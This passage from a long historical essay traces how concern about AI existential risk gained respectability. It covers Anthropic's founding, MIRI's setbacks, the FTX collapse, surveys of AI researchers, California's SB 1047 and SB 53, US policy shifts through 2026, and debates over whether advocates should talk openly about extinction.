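OpenAI announced the departure in friendly terms. It said that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei explained in 2023 that his group had believed models would keep getting better as companies used more computing power to train them, but that computing power alone wouldn't give the models good values. The group's members trusted one another and wanted to build a company around both ideas.

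Journalists have often blamed the split on OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Amodei denied this in a 2024 interview, and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could leave with people you trust and pursue your own. This explanation makes the company he runs look good, but it fits his record, since he had led much of OpenAI's work on making models bigger and continued that work at Anthropic.

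In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the San Juan conference. Some people already worried that OpenAI had made coordination harder by giving DeepMind a rival, and Anthropic added a third company. Its supporters could reply that a careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models and push its competitors to adopt better practices.

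The split changes how we should read the last milestone, the signatures of 2023. To a considerable extent, people who already believed in the danger had come to run the companies. Amodei had co-written one of the earlier milestones, Altman had helped to found OpenAI partly out of concern about AI, and Hassabis had helped to organise the San Juan conference. The standard story instead treats the people who build AI as the last to be convinced.

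### MIRI loses hope

By 2020 MIRI was far richer than in 2015, when $300,000 from FLI's grants was important news. It expected to spend just over $7.4 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million, but its research was going badly.

Companies train modern AI by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. The resulting models often work well, but engineers can't easily tell how they reach their answers. In 2017 MIRI started looking for practical foundations for AI that wouldn't depend on this kind of machine learning and would be easier to align. It kept most of the work private.

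In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. The work had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some of the staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the programme or looked for new ideas. MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other researchers.

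This was unusually frank for an institute that depended on donations, and it chose not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter. But because so much of the research was private, outsiders couldn't judge which of Soares's three explanations was right, or learn much from the failure.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He argued that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI, and that people would think more clearly if they stopped assuming otherwise. They should aim to improve the logarithm of the odds of survival:

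log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that humanity survives. Doubling the odds of survival adds what Yudkowsky treated as one unit of dignity. Raising p from 50 to about 67 per cent adds one unit, as does raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. The measure therefore gives someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless a reason to keep working, but no reason to gamble on a desperate plan that only makes sense if success is close.

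TIME (2023) overstated the case when it reported that Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat" and that MIRI was changing its mission. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the post honestly described Yudkowsky's outlook but that its title was a joke. MIRI did not require its researchers to share his view. Five of them had answered a survey the year before, and they put the chance of AI going badly wrong at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent, though five replies may not represent the whole team.

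Readers disagreed about the post. One said it had convinced them to start working on alignment, because they could no longer assume that the experts would solve it. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* called the framing depressing and doubted that it would help people improve the odds, even if Yudkowsky was right about them. (An "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win.)

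A field can become respectable while its problems remain unsolved, so a failed research programme doesn't contradict the standard story. But Soares's own change of mind weakens one of the story's best-known claims, his description of San Juan as a "turning point". In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, he gave only a 5 per cent chance that people would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His colleague recalled that Soares's estimate of humanity's chances rose to at least 10 per cent after San Juan, where he was impressed by the spirit of cooperation and some of the key people. He later lowered it, partly because the political situation had worsened and partly because he decided that those people hadn't understood the problem as well as he had thought.

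Yudkowsky, meanwhile, switched from trying to make AI safe to telling people not to build it. He appeared on a cryptocurrency podcast in February 2023 expecting to be ignored, but told TIME that "people listened instead". In an article for the magazine that March, he called for a total halt to development and for international agreements that would allow airstrikes on rogue data centres. A reporter raised the article at the White House briefing where Karine Jean-Pierre laughed. Yudkowsky had reached a national audience without softening his views, which counts against the idea that the subject advanced only because people learned to present it moderately.

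### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps up to $1 billion, for work on AI, pandemics and other threats to the long-term future. By the end of June it had committed $132 million in 262 grants and investments. In September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its staff's estimates of the danger from AI, including any that they were worrying too much. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues also led a funding round for Anthropic, as Rice and Naik record, and put in about $500 million.

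In November, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, ran out of money to repay its customers. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November. They wrote that the fund probably could not honour many of its promised grants, and condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. The company filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried said he had made serious mistakes but never meant to defraud anyone. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

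The loss of these grants is the clearest contradiction of a steady rise. Organisations that had hired people and planned projects around the money lost it within a week, and some that had already spent their grants wondered whether they would have to return them. But the grants had shown that one very rich man and his advisers cared about the subject, not that it was widely accepted, so losing them didn't mean that scientists or the public had changed their minds.

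FTX was also connected to the last milestone, the statement for which CAIS gathered signatures. Lawyers for the bankrupt company found that it had paid CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and in October 2023 they asked a court to help them find out what had happened to the money. There is no sign that CAIS knew about the fraud. Few people were discussing the payments when the statement came out, even though FTX's founder had recently disgraced the field's donors.

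### January 2023

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to the Extropians' discussion list in the mid-1990s. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur while discussing how offensive statements sound. He said he was releasing the email himself because he had heard that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. He called the email disgusting, said it didn't represent his views then or now, and pointed out that he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it.

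Many readers thought the new apology made matters worse. In it, Bostrom rejected the slur and the whole email, but he left the question of genetic differences in intelligence to others, saying it was outside his expertise. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a leading organisation in the movement, condemned his words. Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom, told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

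A few days after the apology, the Swedish magazine Expo, which monitors extremism, reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation linked to Nya Dagbladet, an online newspaper that Expo described as far-right. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, had signed a letter of intent, and his brother had written for the newspaper. FLI answered that the offer had depended on further checks, that it had rejected the proposal in November after learning more about the newspaper, and that it had paid nothing. It denied that Tegmark's family would have benefited, but accepted that people could reasonably ask why it had considered the proposal.

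FLI's offer is mostly irrelevant to the standard story. FLI badly failed to check the grant, but the grant had nothing to do with AI research, and the episode didn't stop tens of thousands of people from signing FLI's pause letter that spring. Bostrom's email matters more. Its racism doesn't weaken his arguments about superintelligence, but *Superintelligence* had owed part of its influence to his standing, and his name could now put people off. Anyone who counts his prestige as a reason for the field's rise also has to count the damage to it.

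FHI, the institute Bostrom led when he wrote the book, closed on 16 April 2024. In its final account, FHI blamed years of conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, well before the email became public.

### Why the scandals didn't stop the statement

CAIS published the extinction statement six and a half months after FTX went bankrupt. If public acceptance had depended on effective altruism's reputation, signatures would have been very hard to get at that time.

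Part of the explanation is luck. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing, and by the spring, journalists who wrote about AI had a more interesting subject than a cryptocurrency fund. Millions of people could try the technology and see that it was improving, without relying on philosophers or philanthropists to tell them.

The warnings were also coming from different people. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had scientific reputations that nothing Bankman-Fried or Bostrom had done could damage, and a reader could believe Hinton without ever having heard of effective altruism.

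The field had other funders too. The Future Fund had existed for less than a year, while Open Philanthropy had been making grants for AI safety since 2015. Rice and Naik report that Tallinn's giving, much of it for AI safety, reached $15–20 million in 2021. Companies also paid for a growing share of the research. Losing FTX's money hurt the organisations that depended on it, but most of the field's senior researchers could keep working.

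CAIS also asked for so little that even a scientist who distrusted the whole movement could sign. A request for money, or for a law giving these organisations new powers, would have been a harder test of how much trust they had left.

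## Did acceptance of AI risk in fact rise steadily?

Acceptance of AI risk has risen steadily only in the weakest sense, that studying the risk has become more acceptable almost every year since 2014. AI researchers thought disaster about as likely in 2023 as they had in 2016. Governments and companies moved towards acting on the risk in 2023, mostly away from it in 2024 and 2025, and back towards it in 2026.

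### Permission to study

By an insider's count, fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment in mid-2014. Stephen McAleese, who adds up full-time jobs organisation by organisation, estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Some of this growth comes from a wider definition, because the 2014 figure covers only alignment, while nearly half of McAleese's 2025 total worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical jobs. But a wider definition can't plausibly explain the whole increase from fewer than five people to about 1,100.

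AI safety is still a small field compared with the rest of AI. Fewer than 3 per cent of the conference papers in Roytburg and Miller's initial set used safety terms without also using ethics terms. But this method misses work that began as safety research and became ordinary engineering, such as training models on human feedback.

Funding didn't rise smoothly for the organisations that had relied on FTX. But by the count in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, total funding for AI governance still grew in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed.

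Other AI researchers also became more supportive of AI safety research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares answers to the same question from three surveys. The share of respondents who thought society should prioritise AI safety research more rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023.

The surveys defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI, and gave examples ranging from making models easier to interpret to studying existential risk. In 2023, half of the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias in AI models, which made no detectable difference to the answers. A researcher could therefore support more safety research without having extinction in mind.

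The 2023 respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. This resembles the polite lack of interest David Krueger met at conferences after 2016.

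### The 5 per cent that hardly moved

Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll asked when superintelligence would arrive, but not whether it would be dangerous. A few months later, the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked about both. The researchers wrote to every author they could reach from the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. They told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents then assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

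Katja Grace's team repeated the question in 2022 and 2023. A different team asked a similar question in 2019 (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

| Survey | Who received it | Replies | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2019 | Authors from the same two conferences | 524 | 20% | 2% |
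| 2022 | Half the authors from the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | Authors from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

The median researcher gave the same answer in the 2023 survey as in the 2016 survey. The 2016 survey closed in the month "Concrete Problems" came out, and the 2023 survey opened in October, less than five months after the extinction statement. The Asilomar conference, the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google all took place between the two surveys.

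The dip in 2019 may not mean much, because Zhang and colleagues used a less demanding definition of machine intelligence. They asked most respondents about machines that could do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. People may reasonably find such machines less frightening than ones that outperform everyone at everything.

No survey from before 2014 gives a fair baseline. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The lower figures in later surveys are more likely due to differences in who was polled than to a fall in concern after *Superintelligence* was published. The earlier poll included participants in a conference on human-level AI.

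Opinion can also change without moving the median. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Researchers seem to have become less worried in the same year that the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement.

But the same surveys also asked more directly about extinction, and the answers stayed flat. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports that researchers put the chance of future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at an average of 15.7 per cent in 2022 and 16.2 per cent in 2023. The median was 5 per cent both times. So we can't be confident that worry fell, but there is no sign that it rose.

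### How much is a 5 per cent worth?

Another group of respondents got a narrower version of the extinction question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice that for the broader question. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction. No respondent saw both questions, so the difference in wording was apparently enough to double the median. These surveys might therefore have had trouble detecting a similar shift in researchers' real opinions between 2016 and 2023.

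Grace and colleagues cite as a warning an experiment with college graduates that found a far bigger effect. Participants' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of some very unlikely events as examples. AI researchers are probably better with numbers than those participants, but many who wrote 5 per cent may have meant "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

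Critics have focused on who replied. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she speculated that the sample might over-represent junior people and those keen to be heard.

There are good answers to this objection. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the estimates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace defends the surveys, explaining that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95 per cent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Only about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or not at all about the subject, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment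 was still 5 per cent.

That last result is a strong defence against the charge that activists inflated the numbers, but it is also a problem for the standard story. If people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, then reading Bostrom or signing an open letter can't have produced it. The 5 per cent looks more like researchers' default answer than a conclusion advocates had persuaded them to accept.

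In 2023, 55 per cent of respondents also thought that concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59 per cent the year before. Seven months after FLI's pause letter, 38 per cent said faster progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 35 per cent preferred slower progress.

Two other answers did change. The median researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022, where it stayed, but researchers didn't become more afraid of the worst case. The year by which they expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, then jumped to 2047 in 2023. A danger that stays at 5 per cent but comes thirteen years sooner is more urgent, but the question about outcomes can't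 measure this because people answer it assuming the machines already exist.

Newer evidence is harder to compare. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. Researchers at University College London received responses from 4,260 AI researchers in 2024, an even larger sample, but only 4 per cent of those invited took part.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78 per cent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main steps in the argument of Bostrom's book a decade earlier. Most of these experts therefore accepted something like his conclusion without knowing the term for one of his premises.

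*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most alarming recent numbers. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Late in 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. But either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. Someone could expect several of these and still think extinction absurd, so the result isn't evidence that the 5 per cent has now changed.

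### What the public worries about

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in December 2022 and 52 per cent in August 2023, and it was still about half in 2025. Public concern therefore rose in one jump, within nine months, and then levelled off.

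Public concern about AI was mostly not about extinction. Jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance ranked relatively high among people's fears. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic. It also cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency.

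A politician who reads these polls has a reason to regulate AI but not much reason to talk about extinction. Some advocates think ordinary worries about AI can help build concern about extinction too. In March 2026, a San Francisco protest against the race to build more powerful AI drew at most a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a campaign group, told Transformer that conversations about extinction won't bring people to a protest.

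### From a veto to an accord

The first big test of whether politicians would act came in August 2024, when the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that CAIS had co-sponsored. It would have required companies that trained the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued companies that failed to comply. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it, although Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill.

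Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for something risky.

Opponents of SB 1047 had argued that a small, well-funded movement reached politicians before mainstream researchers noticed. Their claim about the timing had some merit, but the surveys only partly support their argument. Most researchers thought AI safety research deserved more priority, and more than a third gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, so CAIS's worry was not confined to a fringe. But none of the surveys measured support for the bill, and people who support safety research can still oppose regulation.

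The next setbacks came quickly. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In February, Paris hosted the successor to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. The French named it the AI Action Summit and gave much of the programme to investment and jobs. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

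Three days after the summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Despite its new name, the British institute kept working on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a clear loss for people in AI ethics. People in AI safety still had a government body that tested powerful models for the dangers they cared about most.

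Some laws advanced even at this low point. On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

By May 2026 attitudes in Washington had changed. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reported that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". CAISI had signed new voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with OpenAI and Anthropic. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders had brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for cooperation. On the right, more than 60 of Trump's allies had signed a letter organised by Humans First asking the government to vet every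 AI model before release.

CAIS has been working for this, so its headline deserves some caution. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the planned talks with China were about keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors. A person can worry about criminals and terrorists using AI without believing that it might escape human control. The newsletter also reports that Elon Musk told the jury in his case against OpenAI that AI could kill everyone. The judge called a break, and then told him "not to talk about extinction again". She was keeping a contract trial on its subject, but the episode shows that people could still react to the topic differently in different settings.

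The demands grew in July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration had told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which is not what Bostrom meant by the word.

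The accord's commitments are voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

Dario Amodei asked for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and for the government to have the power to block risky training. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

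David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that a leading company was trying to shape the rules to suit itself, much as critics had said of Altman's proposed licences in 2023. But a power to block training would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including the one Amodei runs.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Unlike signing a statement, this required the company to give something up, and it is hard to find an earlier case in which a leading company postponed training for such a reason. But the sacrifice was small, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the pause would postpone dangerous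 capabilities by two or three days.

### Arguments or language models?

In his memoir, Krueger describes the next big change after 2016 as technological. He says large language models showed AI researchers that the problems people in AI safety had worried about for a decade were real and practical. He had spent years arguing with his colleagues, but he doesn't think arguments finally won them over. A rival view is that advocates had already given people the concepts, institutions and permission to take the danger seriously when the models came.

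The two views predict different timing. If advocacy was the main cause, opinions should have changed between 2016 and 2022, the years of "Concrete Problems", Asilomar and the first safety workshops. If language models were the main cause, opinions should have changed most after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

| Measure | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
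| Researchers who want safety research to have more priority | 49% → 68% | 68% → 70% |
| Researchers' median for an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% → 5% | 5% → 5% |
| Year with an even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 → 2060 | 2060 → 2047 |
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | not asked in 2016 | 38% → 52% |

Each view is partly right. Nearly all the recorded growth in support for safety research came before ChatGPT, as we'd expect if years of papers, grants and workshops had made the subject acceptable. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also came out in those years, so improvements in AI could explain the growth instead. But researchers' expectations about when powerful AI would arrive hardly changed before 2022, so those improvements are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

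ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably explain most of the thirteen-year shift in researchers' forecasts. The extinction statement does not address timing, and an open letter seems unlikely to have made thousands of specialists revise their forecasts when they could try the new models themselves.

The flat median is a problem for both views. After nine years of advocacy and the most impressive year of AI progress so far, the typical researcher thought disaster no more likely than before. Krueger may well be right that language models made problems such as reward hacking impossible to ignore, but a researcher can recognise a practical fault in today's models and still expect engineers to fix it.

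The political record fits even less well with the idea that acceptance of AI risk rises as models improve. Models improved throughout 2024 and 2025, yet in those years Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Vance spoke in Paris about AI's opportunities. Better AI can make politicians more afraid of falling behind as easily as it can make them afraid of AI. Which fear is stronger depends on who is in office and what the models can visibly do.

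In 2026 the American government dropped its hands-off approach to AI because Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, could speed up complex cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of a New York Times report. This is the clearest case of a capability changing a policy. But when officials wanted models tested, they could turn to CAISI, which the Biden administration had founded as a safety institute in the months after the extinction statement. Without that earlier work, they would have had to start from nothing, or might have treated Mythos purely as a matter for the intelligence agencies.

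The available data can't show how much each cause contributed. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement all came within six months, while the surveys were more than a year apart. Pew's jump in public concern covers nearly the same months. No country got the language models without the warnings, so there is no comparison group. Surveying the same researchers repeatedly would help, but Zhang and colleagues could match only 49 people between 2016 and 2019. Those 49 moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change is too uncertain to mean much.

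The causes were also linked from the start, because worry about AI helped create OpenAI and safety researchers helped develop the method it used to train ChatGPT. If their work made the language models arrive sooner, then some of the apparent effect of technology is a delayed and unintended effect of advocacy.

Arguments and events can also affect the same person, one after the other. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a long-time reader of the field's websites recalls finding Yudkowsky's case intellectually convincing in 2022 but doing little about it, because it "didn't feel that real". The writer credits a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face with finally changing that, but had already spent years reading about what such an incident might mean.

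## What did the pursuit of respectability cost?

Some people inside the field think that winning endorsements also did harm, although each one is a gain in the standard story. They argue that advocates softened their message so much that listeners missed the danger, and that worries about reputation drew money away from the people who founded the field. They also argue that advocates courted billionaires and officials instead of the public, whose support they needed.

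### The dinner with an elected official

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

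Soares thinks people who seem ashamed of worrying about extinction teach their listeners that the worry is shameful. Many advocates avoid mentioning extinction and talk about something more palatable, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons. He calls this cowardice, referring to what people say and not their tone. Avoiding the subject wastes a meeting, and he thinks it can also make listeners suspicious.

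Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. He had advised its drafters to write explicitly about extinction. If they believed everyone might die, he asks, why did they propose a bill about annual safety reports? That description undersells the bill, which would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He argues that politicians never understood what the bill was for, and he quotes Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who described AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies. Soares also admits that the veto doesn't settle anything, because a friend who helped draft the bill concluded that it had already been slightly too controversial.

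He has better evidence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt 2025 book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, so its bluntness evidently didn't put them off, but none had endorsed it publicly when Soares wrote.

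MIRI had made bluntness its policy a year earlier. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set itself the goal of persuading the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and to stay within the "Overton window", the range of views people can voice without seeming extreme. She gave three reasons for refusing:

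- Many other organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private, so somebody should say it openly.
- Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them.
- MIRI is asking for so much that only the full argument could persuade anyone to do it.

The last reason is the most convincing, but it applies only to people who want something as drastic as a shutdown. An advocate who wants companies to test their models can make an honest case by citing only the risk of cyberattacks. Duleba also accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it to meetings, at least for a while.

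### Was the mild version a mistake?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, challenged Soares in the discussion below *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thought a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. He also thought opinion in Washington had shifted "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better". Soares answered that congressional staff had been receptive since he started meeting them in the summer of 2023, and he gave some of the credit to blunt advocates. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already out by then, so the date fits either explanation. Soares also recalled that he had expected an explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for the wider debate.

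Newsom later signed the milder SB 53, which supports the drafters' view more than Soares's. Mild framing had also helped "Concrete Problems" win over researchers.

Blunt advocacy has also failed. The companies ignored the pause letter, and the White House press secretary laughed when a reporter raised Yudkowsky's article in TIME. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a post by another alignment writer, warns that if MIRI tells the public that alignment is nearly hopeless while other specialists say it is achievable, outsiders have an excuse to ignore both.

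However, broadening the message doesn't always bring in more people. One organiser spent about a year at PauseAI, a protest group, trying to recruit people who had other complaints about AI. The organiser persuaded the administrators of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, which had 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but the material got no response. Campaigns about copyright did little better. The organiser now thinks extinction should be at the centre of everything the group does. Alex McCoy of Humans First drew the opposite lesson from his own campaigning, so neither case is strong evidence.

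Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI before Soares and later joined Open Philanthropy, offers the best reply to the charge of cowardice. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he writes that since 2010 he has believed, based on his own reasoning, that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, but that he is less sure once he allows for the views of other thoughtful people. He thinks he and Yudkowsky differ mainly over how confident anyone can be about technology that doesn't exist yet. A person who speaks of a "worryingly high chance" of disaster may therefore be saying exactly what they believe.

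This is a good defence of people who are uncertain, but not of anyone who privately fears extinction but talks publicly about Iranian nuclear material. Muehlhauser would probably agree, since he wants people more confident than he is to make their case loudly and repeatedly.

### Three texts side by side

FLI's 2015 letter, the 2023 extinction statement and FLI's 2025 call for a prohibition became steadily more explicit, so comparing them is a rough test of what is lost by using plain wording.

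| | 2015 letter | 2023 statement | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Unspecified "potential pitfalls" | Extinction | Superintelligence |
| Request | More research to make AI "robust and beneficial" | Make reducing the risk "a global priority" | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Signatures | Over 8,600 by the end of the year | More than 350 at launch | Over 15,000 on the first day, later over 134,000 |
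| Notable supporters | Musk, Hassabis, Bengio, Etzioni, Huang | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio | Hinton, Bengio, Susan Rice, Steve Bannon |
| What a signatory could still believe | Superintelligence is impossible | The risk is 1 per cent, and companies should keep building | The ban should last two years, or forever |

Because FLI's 2015 open letter was vaguely worded, committed sceptics signed it and FLI gained enough goodwill to start a research programme. But readers could learn almost nothing from the signatures about what any signatory feared.

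The 2023 statement described the danger clearly, and the heads of three leading companies still signed it. It probably could not have kept a sceptic like Oren Etzioni as a signatory. Because it proposed no remedy, executives could sign it and continue training larger models.

The 2025 call fixed this problem. FLI apparently lost the support of the heads of the leading companies, but it gained that of former officials from both American parties. The text still left some room for interpretation, since it didn't specify how many scientists had to agree for the agreement to count as broad.

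As the requests became clearer, the people who could most easily carry them out stopped signing. This change is more informative than the signature totals. The totals can't show that blunt wording attracts more people, because CAIS sought out prominent signatories while FLI opened its 2025 call to anyone.

Mild wording is easier to defend if it leads people to support something stronger later. Bengio signed all three texts, as a defender of the 2015 letter might have hoped. Etzioni also signed the 2015 letter, but the following year he published his poll against Bostrom. Both men could join the discussion by signing the letter, but it gave neither a reason to change his mind.

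### Who could still get a grant?

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. This discussion site is the main meeting place of the rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Habryka's complaint is about Open Philanthropy and its largest funder, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

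In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton, 2025), a podcast episode, Habryka argues that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy's staff then had to avoid projects that might embarrass him. Habryka thinks even good projects had to be obviously low-risk, because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

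He had gone further in 2024, when he wrote that he could hardly think of anyone who had shaped the field and could still get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they thought most important. His list of people who no longer could included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. He made exceptions for a few people, such as Paul Christiano.

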